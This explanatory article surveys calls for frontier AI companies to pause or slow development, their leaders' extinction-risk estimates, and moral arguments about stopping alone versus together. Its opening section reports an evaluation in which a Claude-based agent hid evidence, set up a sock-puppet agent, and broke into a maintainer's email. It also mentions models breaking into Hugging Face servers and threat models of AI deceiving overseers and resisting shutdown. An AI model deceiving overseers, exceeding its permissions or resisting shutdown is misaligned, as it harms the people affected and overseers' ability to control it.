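# Calls for AI companies to halt or slow development, and why their warnings of extinction have rarely led them to act alone at a cost

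## The calls to slow down and the warnings behind them

A few companies build the most capable AI models in the world. The best known are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI. People in the field call these companies, and the best current models, the frontier. The leaders of all four have said, or signed a statement saying, that AI could wipe out humanity, yet all four companies have kept building it. Since March 2023, scientists and campaigners, and more recently some of the companies' own employees and executives, have called on developers to stop or slow down. Companies have rarely done so alone when they stood to lose something by it.

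The feared disasters fall roughly into two groups. People might use a capable model to design a biological weapon or knock out critical infrastructure, or AI systems might escape human control, deceive their overseers and resist being shut down. Warnings of extinction usually concern loss of control, and the argument for them starts with how developers train models. In a standard method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give answers that would be rated highly. But a model that gives answers people like does not necessarily have the goals its developers intended, as the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told an audience in Toronto in November 2026.

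*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports an example that came up at the same event. During a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Claude posted malicious code to GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer stood in the way, the agent hid the evidence, set up a second agent that posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request, and broke into the maintainer's email. The fear is that systems far more capable than the people supervising them could behave similarly, especially if AI begins doing the research that produces better AI (recursive self-improvement) faster than anyone can follow.

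### What developers have said about the risk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. The signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk* include Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind; Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist; two co-founders of xAI; and Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

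The sentence is a remarkable admission, but it commits its signatories to almost nothing. "Global priority" leaves open who should do what, so a signatory could have immediately gone back to training the next model without contradicting it. The center had a narrower aim, though, which was to let people who took the risk seriously find out how many others did too.

Several leaders have since estimated what insiders call p(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity. Asked for his estimate in September 2025, Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go really, really well. Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reports his answer and Musk's estimate, which has gone as high as 20%. Musk said in July 2025 that AI would most likely turn out well, and that if it didn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen."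 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has called the underlying risk "actually pretty high." He remains optimistic because he thinks humanity will rally as the risk climbs, an argument summarized in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

In July 2026 Altman declined to put a number on the risk of extinction from AI, and in September he called the risk unacceptable but, when asked about a figure of 10%, said he did not know how anyone could make such an estimate (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman Won't Do IPO This Year, Calls AI Extinction Risk 'Unacceptable'*, 2026).

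That 10% figure had come from inside Anthropic a few days earlier. Jacob Coxon, a researcher there who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned with a post accusing the companies of "gambling with our lives," which drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within the next decade above 10%, a risk almost nobody would accept from an airplane or a drug. He also said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence (AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) under human control. Such figures had circulated among researchers for years, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes millions of people encountering them for the first time that week and taking them as a safety alarm.

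These numbers are not worth much as measurements. Hinton, whose own range is 10% to 20%, says that anyone who offers such a figure is "just making a wild guess." Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, agrees that every figure is a guess, and his own guess is that AI doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports both remarks, along with an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. So wide a spread supports Shendruk's complaint in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) that the percentages lend scientific authority to claims with no data behind them. The figures also don't all describe the same event. Hubinger was talking about everybody dying within ten years, while Amodei's "really, really badly" could include much less severe outcomes, and he set no date. The numbers show only that several of the people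 building the technology say they regard catastrophe as a real possibility, with a risk far above the level that other industries have to rule out.

The latest warnings are also the most specific. Paul Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback while at OpenAI, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the foundation that oversees the company. On 9 November he opened the Hinton Lectures, a public series in Toronto, by saying that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover. AI systems pursuing their own goals would control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die. If development continues as fast as possible,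 he puts the chance of a takeover in those three years at "something like a coin flip."

A week later, Christiano said on a podcast that the risk over the next year alone was closer to 10% than 1%, and gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within the year unless the industry slows. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board. His estimates are personal judgments, no better grounded in data than the others. They carry some extra weight because, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe. Hinton, who hosted the lectures, similarly admitted that he had spent his career assuming machines smarter than people would be a good thing.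 He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

### What campaigners have asked for

The first prominent call to slow down came on 22 March 2023, two months before the extinction statement, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to pause "for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them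 "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit the growth of the computing power behind them, and the signatories replied that "that point is now."

The open letter calling for a six-month pause asked for less than its reputation suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) says the letter did not ask anyone to stop AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market. It suggests defining "more powerful than GPT-4" by the amount of computation in a training run, which outsiders could in principle track. It also says six months is too short for other countries to catch up, but concedes that the regulators and auditing bodies the letter wanted would take longer than that to build. The pause would therefore end before the institutions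 meant to make it worthwhile were ready, so its value rested on the hope that companies would use the time to start cooperating.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The organizers had guessed in advance at a reason, which was that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going.

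On 22 October 2025 the same institute made a different kind of request, calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement specifies no number of months and names no existing model. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories including Bengio, Hinton, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry and a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The number of signatories later passed 134,000. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers say might cause extinction, and denied that it was a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense. That is a fair account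 of the logic, though a company trying to build superintelligence would effectively face a ban for as long as scientists disagreed.

In 2026 the calls began to come from inside the industry. In July, employees of AI companies published a joint statement supporting a coordinated slowdown. On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace, and within nine hours Musk, Altman and Hassabis had endorsed its direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of the essay and the endorsements. In November Anthropic announced it would delay training its next model.

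Most Americans also think AI is developing too fast. In a poll published on 8 October 2026 by the Associated Press and NORC, a research center, 64% of US adults said so, while 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half felt that strongly about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is President Trump's reason for opposing a slowdown. Still, people who say AI is developing too fast may not want anyone to stop developing it.

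An earlier poll, which the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, dealt more directly with stopping. In it, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% backed the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, summarized this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence." That overstates the result, because people who didn't endorse the status quo were not necessarily opposed to a race.

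### Halt or slowdown, training or release, alone or together

"Stop AI" can mean several quite different things, and people on both sides of the argument slide between them.

In a halt, or pause, a company stops training more capable models, either for a set time (as in the 2023 letter) or until some condition is met (as in the 2025 statement). In a slowdown, which the executives call pacing, it keeps training more capable models but less quickly, so that safety work can keep up. Altman wrote in September 2026 that pacing does not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (ABC7, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, 2026). That standard is hard to check. An inspector with access to a company's computers could tell whether a large training run was going on. To confirm a slowdown, the inspector would also have to know how fast the company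 would have gone otherwise, and perhaps even the company doesn't know that.

The calls also differ in what they want stopped. The 2023 letter was about training. Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, instead asked for government power over release. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain size, and the government could block any that posed unacceptable risks, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. He acknowledged that harsher measures might become necessary, perhaps soon. Control over release would prevent much of the misuse by the public, but it would not stop a model from causing harm before its release, which has already happened. ABC7 reports that one of the OpenAI models that broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face was a more capable model that OpenAI was still testing internally.

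Christiano instead thinks developers should for now stop improving their training algorithms, because their security is too weak to prevent theft. If a company later slowed down for safety, an adversary with the stolen methods could race ahead. He thinks fixing the security would take months, possibly six to twelve. Constantin notes that Christiano admits few people share his view.

The last distinction is between unilateral action, conditional pledges and coordinated action. Unilateral action is a step one company takes without waiting for its rivals or the law. A conditional pledge is a promise to stop or slow down if named others do the same, and it requires nothing of the company until they do. Coordinated action binds several companies at once, by agreement or by legislation. The 2023 letter called for coordinated action by "all key actors," so a company that ignored it could truthfully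 say that nobody had asked it to stop alone.

### Why a costly act is better evidence than a statement

After the September endorsements David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture," meaning rules that favor the leading companies. Hubinger's post had met the same suspicion. It came weeks before a stock-market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and readers widely took it for either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing. Its wording fit both readings, and such statements are weak evidence of belief because a leader has reason to issue a warning whether they believe it or merely want attention, friendlier regulators or a product that sounds powerful.

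A costly action is a step that gives up revenue, control or lead (the time a rival would need to match the company's best model) and that a company indifferent to the risk would not take. The second condition matters most, because a company that holds back a model that isn't ready to sell gives up little and shows little about how seriously it takes the risk. Coxon's resignation meets the definition on a small scale, since he gave up his job over what he said.

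Some invented numbers illustrate the size of the difference. Suppose an outsider thinks a company's leaders are equally likely to believe in the danger or be indifferent to it, and that 90% of believers and 60% of the indifferent would issue a public warning. On hearing a warning, the outsider should raise the estimate that the leaders are believers from 50% to only 60%, because 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6. If the company instead gave up six months of its lead, which 30% of believers but only 3% of the indifferent would do, the estimate should rise from 50% to 91%.

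The same arithmetic applies to a company that gives up nothing. On these numbers, 70% of believers and 97% of the indifferent would carry on, so an outsider who sees no sacrifice should lower their estimate that the company is sincere only from 50% to 42%. But if 90% of believers would stop, the estimate should fall to 9%. Sacks's inference therefore depends on what a sincere company would do in this position, and sincere people disagree about that. A leader can think the technology may kill everyone and also think that stopping alone would only hand the lead to somebody more reckless.

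People who have looked at this record hold four main views. Some say a company that believes its product might kill everyone should stop making it, even if every rival continues. Others say a cautious company does more good by staying at the frontier, where it can study the most dangerous models and influence rivals and governments. Many of the executives and employees who spoke up in 2026 want companies to slow down together, because one that slows alone falls behind and may change nothing. Others think the warnings are overstated and that a slowdown would do harm by delaying the benefits of AI and helping China catch up.

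## The view that a company should stop even if it stops alone

In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that one frontier company, no matter which, should shut down alone and announce that it does not want to "be responsible for building the thing that kills us all."

Protesters have made similar demands. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and called on the company to stop. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet also went on hunger strike that month, outside Google DeepMind's office in London, but they asked only that Hassabis say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other major companies agreed to do the same.

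Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, condemn every frontier company, but they want a worldwide law. PauseAI, a protest movement, likewise campaigns for a treaty. Many people think each company is wrong to continue but don't think campaigns should aim to make one company stop alone.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

The best-known person to act on this judgment is Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, in which it learns to predict data. He had moved to Anthropic from OpenAI partly because of its reputation for safety. He thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure around it, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher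 quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he did not accuse either company of faking that work.

CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes Coxon's account of why his colleagues carry on. Many at OpenAI, he wrote, "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes." He said people at Anthropic do understand them, but believe nobody else will act responsibly, so they must get there first. Coxon called accepting that race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack." He argued that anyone who wants to rush through alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists.

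Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares there would have vested, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would make it cut corners later. He is therefore more a witness to what people inside the companies believe than a whistleblower.

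Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, faults Coxon for publishing no documents, naming no project that regulators could shut down and suggesting no legislation. She is right that a regulator would have had little to act on, although Coxon did mention agreements between US companies to slow down and, if necessary, a temporary ban on improving models. But his argument doesn't depend on misconduct. If running the risk at all is wrong, a company can do wrong while following all its own rules.

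### The argument from imposed risk

Set out in steps, the moral argument goes like this:

1. The company believes that developing more capable models carries a substantial chance of killing a very large number of people.
2. Those people have not agreed to bear that chance.
3. No benefit the company expects to bring them entitles it to impose that chance on them without their agreement.
4. So the company must stop, whatever other companies do.

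The argument starts from what the company itself believes, so it works even if outsiders don't share the company's fears. Statements by Anthropic's staff make those beliefs easy to establish. Besides Hubinger's estimate, his colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a post, in a personal capacity, that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are" (quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

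Queally (2026) reports that Hubinger considers the risk from present models low and fears a superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement. A company could accept the whole argument and still train one more model if it was confident that model would not be the dangerous one. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, doubts that anyone can have that confidence. He compares further progress to dancing across a minefield, and wants the law to set its limit early because nobody knows which step will set off a mine.

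The claim about consent is harder to dispute. In his 2023 essay for TIME, *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that the dead would include "children who did not choose this." In his later essay, he would let customers and sellers decide about a product that endangers only customers who understand the risk, but superintelligence could kill people on the other side of the planet who never bought anything. Still, nobody could get the individual consent of eight billion people to anything. Elected governments might approve the risk on their citizens' behalf, which would weaken the objection for those citizens, but letting development go ahead by default is far from such approval.

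Philosophers would object most to the claim about benefits. Taken literally, it would forbid even driving, since every driver imposes a small chance of death on pedestrians who never agreed to it. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson later proposed that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving plausibly meets this standard, because pedestrians benefit from roads too and the law restrains every driver. A company that decides on its own to take a 10% chance of killing everyone does not meet it, and could never compensate the people it harmed. A narrower claim survives, that expected benefits do not entitle a company to impose so large a chance of death by its own decision. A company that put the chance at one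 in a billion could accept this narrower claim and keep building.

Yudkowsky and Soares barely need to appeal to consent. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, their book argues that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, that it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and that all existing plans to prevent this are doomed. If death is nearly certain, there are no benefits to set against it. Consent matters much more to the case for stopping made by people who put the chance of extinction nearer one in ten.

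### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

Companies mostly resist the last step of this argument, that a company should stop "whatever other companies do." Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told NPR that slowing AI is a "collective action problem" (Inskeep and Al-Waheidi, 2026, *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'*). On this account, if one company stops, the others carry on and the public is in as much danger as before.

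The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reply in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It." He began with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and says, correctly, that the research will go on just as well without him. Glover thought there was something shabby about the excuse, since a hired assassin could use it too, but he found it surprisingly hard to say what was wrong with it.

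Part of Glover's answer concerns people who say their own contribution is too small to matter. He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. On the next, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl, so no bandit does any villager noticeable harm, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concluded that a tiny share of a great harm still counts in proportion to its size.

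The same reasoning applies when the harm is extinction. Suppose a company's exit would lower the chance of everyone dying by only a tenth of a percentage point. That would save eight million lives on average (0.001 × 8 billion people), so "we would hardly make a difference" is no defense for staying. But if staying would lower the chance by the same amount, the company would have an equally strong reason to stay, which is the core of the expected-value case for remaining at the frontier.

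Glover's scientist has a better excuse than the bandits, because someone else would do all of his work. If that is true, his refusal protects nobody, and anyone who judges acts by their consequences has to justify it by its side effects, such as the example it sets. Yudkowsky largely accepts that others would also carry on the work in AI. He argues that if Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, the company would fire and replace him, and that if Google gave up AI research altogether, its researchers would move elsewhere and other companies would buy the chips. When AI researchers say that others would take their places if they quit, he writes, "this is true, whether or not you consider it an excuse."

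The fact that others will do something harmful anyway isn't much of an excuse by itself. A man who learns that several people plan to murder his neighbor isn't therefore allowed to do it first. Bernard Williams made a related point in 1973 with the example of George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job in weapons research that will otherwise go to a more zealous rival. Williams thought George could reasonably refuse, because people are specially responsible for what they themselves do.

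A defender of the companies can object that they are trying to prevent a disaster, like a sober passenger who takes the wheel from a drunk driver. The passenger does put the others at some risk, but nobody would blame him. He is justified because he drives better than the drunk. The fact that someone else would drive if he didn't is not enough, since it would equally excuse a second drunk. A company that relies on this comparison therefore has to show that its presence makes the outcome better, which is much harder than showing that its absence would change nothing.

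The reply also assumes that rivals would move just as fast without the company. Anthropic says its safety practices spread because competitors copy them, a theory it calls the race to the top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic races to superintelligence in order to spread its practices this way, and that this induces others to race too. If he is right, Anthropic's own work has partly produced the reckless competitor it cites as a reason to continue.

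Each frontier company can argue that its own departure would change little because the others would continue. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. By that standard, all the frontier companies may be acting wrongly even if each is right about the effect of leaving alone. Parfit's principle gives them a strong reason to stop together, but it is less helpful to a company whose rivals have already refused.

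### A halt as a signal

The moral argument would apply even if nobody noticed the company's exit, but there is also a strategic argument that everybody would notice. Dickens doubts that governments would be unmoved if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars announced that its product might kill everyone and then shut down. He also thinks rivals would find it harder to use competitive pressure as an excuse once one company had refused to give in to it. He concedes that a shutdown probably wouldn't bring about good regulation by itself, and that the company would lose the chance to do more safety research, but he thinks that research does little to reduce the risk. He would also accept a company spending on safety and international coordination until its money ran out.

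*What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* (2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, makes a more modest proposal. Anthropic would stop improving its models for three months, put all its resources into safety, let outsiders verify this and invite rivals to join. The post cites as a precedent Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic initially held back from general release. Afterwards Claudia Plattner, the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity office, called for a German AI safety institute, which the post describes as having seemed unlikely before.

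Several commenters doubted that the Mythos precedent would apply to a pause. With Mythos, Anthropic had pointed to a specific danger that people could understand and partly fix. If it paused over a general fear and resumed three months later with little to show, governments might take its next warning less seriously. One commenter added that banks with large security budgets had told the US Treasury that Mythos was a big deal, so officials did not have to rely on Anthropic's word or its sacrifice. Others thought the company could pause only once, and should wait until more researchers at other companies shared its worries.

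Coxon's resignation is a small test of whether a sacrifice influences anyone. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action within three days. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee. But the Republican leaders who controlled both chambers showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four working days left before the November elections. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and thought such extreme predictions usually damaged the credibility of those who made them. President Trump said "very negative forces" were raising fears of things that wouldn't happen.

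The companies' leaders seemed to respond faster. Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon's post, and Coxon told ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) that this was "a substantial step" toward what he wanted. It is unclear how much Coxon influenced Amodei. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Amodei as saying that he had changed his mind "over the last few months," and he had already signed the employees' petition for a slower pace in July. Coxon was surprised by the reaction and thought the timing had been right. His case is decent evidence that a costly act can quickly win attention, even when the person is little known and the sum is small by the industry's standards. It is not yet known whether a whole company's halt would lead to a law.

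### Why many of them would rather have a law

Yudkowsky prefers legislation because he thinks partial success in stopping AI research is worth almost nothing. Preventing the construction of one coal-fired power station leaves the world slightly cooler, but in his view shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of the people, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. His 2023 essay therefore asked for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries.

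This is also why he has little interest in which company is most careful. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* quotes him calling OpenAI's management "noticeably worse than the pack" and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, before saying the law should treat them all the same.

*Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), a paper from the campaign group ControlAI, calls voluntary commitments by AI companies "inappropriate and insufficient." "Inappropriate" fits the argument about consent, because if a company has no right to gamble with other people's lives, it arguably has no right to decide by itself when the gamble has become safe enough. Coxon wants the leading companies and governments to coordinate, and he fears that preventing a global race may eventually take a ban.

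The moral argument still applies to companies, since a person can think that only a law will work and also that nobody should build the technology in the meantime. But if Yudkowsky is right about how easily others would replace a company that stopped alone, its stopping would save nobody unless its example helped bring about the law.

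## The view that a cautious company should stay at the frontier

The researchers who founded Anthropic in 2021 came from OpenAI, where some had led the training of GPT-3, one of the first modern large language models. They thought AI could go catastrophically wrong and concluded that people who worry about this should help build it. They argued that a careful company can study dangers that appear only in the newest models. They later added that it can also influence its rivals to adopt safer practices. Founders of other AI companies have reasoned similarly.

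### Safety research on the newest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the research argument for staying at the frontier. Anthropic expected many of the most serious problems to arise only in systems close to human ability, so nobody could study them properly in small ones. Some safety methods also need a capable model to work. In debate, for example, two models argue opposite sides of a question so that a person can judge an answer they couldn't have checked alone. Anthropic also thought that if large models were very dangerous, only experiments on them could show it convincingly. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early outside account, the company's leaders believed that nobody can solve alignment separately from building advanced AI.

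Anthropic admitted that this left it with "a difficult trade-off," because safety research could bring dangerous AI sooner. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November anyway. By March 2023 Anthropic was deploying Claude too, saying that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had shrunk.

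The argument shows that safety researchers need access to frontier models, but not that they need to own the company. Anthropic itself now works with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access similar to its employees'. A defender could reply that a company can withdraw such access, and that someone also has to build research findings into products quickly.

The value of the research depends on how hard safety is. If existing methods are nearly enough, catastrophe is unlikely whatever Anthropic does. If safety is difficult but achievable, the company's research could matter a great deal. If it is practically impossible, Anthropic wrote, nobody should build very advanced AI, and the company's job would be to prove this and warn others. If the situation is slightly less hopeless, halting AI progress while safety research catches up might help. Anthropic said it should act as if the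 worst case might be true until it had enough evidence that it wasn't.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks the risk from AI depends heavily on developers' choices, and he rejects the comparison to rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks a careful company can improve its rivals' choices as well as its own. It can publish safety techniques for others to adopt and make responsible behavior so attractive to employees and customers that competitors have to match it. This is the race to the top, and he denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI."

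His main example is hiring. Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to say so to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This partly answers Matuschak's complaint in *Anthropic* that the 2023 statement didn't explain why other labs would pay attention to Anthropic's safety work. Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but suspects that some candidates praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it.

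Amodei says a leading company has more influence but concedes that it "also accelerates the field." He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic "would stop" if it no longer believed AI could be made safe.

The promise to stop if Anthropic loses faith in safe AI is weaker than it sounds. Amodei doesn't say what finding would change his mind, and Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that a world in which safety is impossible might look like one in which it is easy until very powerful systems exist. The burden of proof also seems to have shifted. In the 2023 statement, Anthropic said it should allow for the worst case until evidence ruled it out, but a company that will stop only when it loses faith in safe AI can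 continue without that evidence.

### The same reasoning at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affected society, because advocacy alone would not be enough. It also promised to stop competing and start helping if a careful rival came close to building human-level AI first.

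Altman added another argument in February 2023. He suggested that if developers build powerful AI early, there will be less spare computing power for it to exploit all at once, so it will improve more gradually and society will have more time to adjust. On this view, speeding up now could reduce the risk. But AI companies' own orders drive much of the growth in computing power, so a slower race would probably leave less of it idle. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Altman was saying OpenAI might have to pace development so that society had time to "harden." In September his chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing at all costs "seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes," as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

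Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and the following year Legg called AI his top risk for the century. Hassabis said in 2022 that he had always imagined developers would stop pushing performance as systems neared the danger zone, and would bring in leading scientists to examine them in minute detail. One company could do this alone only if it had a long lead over its competitors. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) attributes a similar plan to Anthropic, despite Amodei's account of the race to the top, and expects the company to have less than a month of lead time for it.

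Musk signed the March 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, but he had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter came out. When he launched the company publicly in July, he said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. He proposed instead to build an AI that was as curious as possible, which he thought would find humanity too interesting to destroy. xAI had nothing more powerful than GPT-4 during those six months, so Musk did not break the letter's terms. But he had evidently decided to compete if the pause failed.

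### Adding up the effects of staying

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone is 20% if a cautious company leaves the field, but 17% if it stays and its rivals copy its safety practices. Staying would then save 240 million lives on average (0.03 × 8 billion), which would make leaving very hard to defend.

But suppose the company's presence also speeds up the field. Its rivals hurry to match its models, investors put in more money, and everyone has less time for safety work. If this adds 5 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe, bringing it to 22%, staying leads to 160 million more deaths on average than leaving. Staying is now the worse choice, even though the company is just as sincere as before and its safety practices are just as good.

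| What the company does | Effect of copied practices | Effect of a faster field | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves | none | none | 20% |
| Stays, with no speed-up | −3 points | none | 17% |
| Stays and leads | −3 points | +5 points | 22% |
| Stays just behind the leader | −2 points | +1 point | 19% |

So the company should stay at the frontier only if the speed-up adds less risk than the copying removes. Nobody has measured the risk from the speed-up, which depends on how many months sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of the company and how much risk each of those months adds. If each month added half a percentage point and the copying removed three points, the company would do net harm once it had brought dangerous AI forward by more than six months.

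In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported an estimate that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. That estimate covers Anthropic's own speed, but the calculation depends on how fast everyone else would move without Anthropic, which no one can observe. The three-point benefit is also a guess, though there is at least some evidence on whether rivals copy safety practices.

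Some insiders have tried to weigh the two effects informally. Shaya Zarkesh, who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and led an internal research infrastructure team, published an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), about three months after leaving. He credits the company with setting important precedents on safety and transparency but finds its overall effect on the world hard to justify. He thinks it sped up the race by pushing the frontier, by helping Chinese developers through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and by pressing OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement.

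Even so, Zarkesh does not ask Anthropic to close. He thinks it is now in "an extraordinary position" to influence how AI develops. These views are consistent, because closing would not undo a speed-up that has already happened, and the decision to stay should depend only on future effects. A company that should never have started could therefore be right to continue. But it could make the same argument every year, however much damage it had done the year before.

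A company can also stay at the frontier without trying to lead, as in the table's last row. Amodei says in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front, but less powerfully. If dropping back slightly lost the company only a little influence and avoided most of the speed-up, it would be better than either leading or leaving. The argument for staying at the frontier is therefore not necessarily an argument for having the best model.

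### Each founder can use the same argument

The main objection is that this reasoning would justify every new company that considers itself more careful than the existing ones. In under fifteen years, people who feared that someone else would build AI carelessly founded five companies to build it. OpenAI's founders did not want Google, which had bought DeepMind in 2014, to build it first. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, started xAI as an alternative to it. In 2024 Sutskever left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build only safe superintelligence and to shield its work from commercial pressure.

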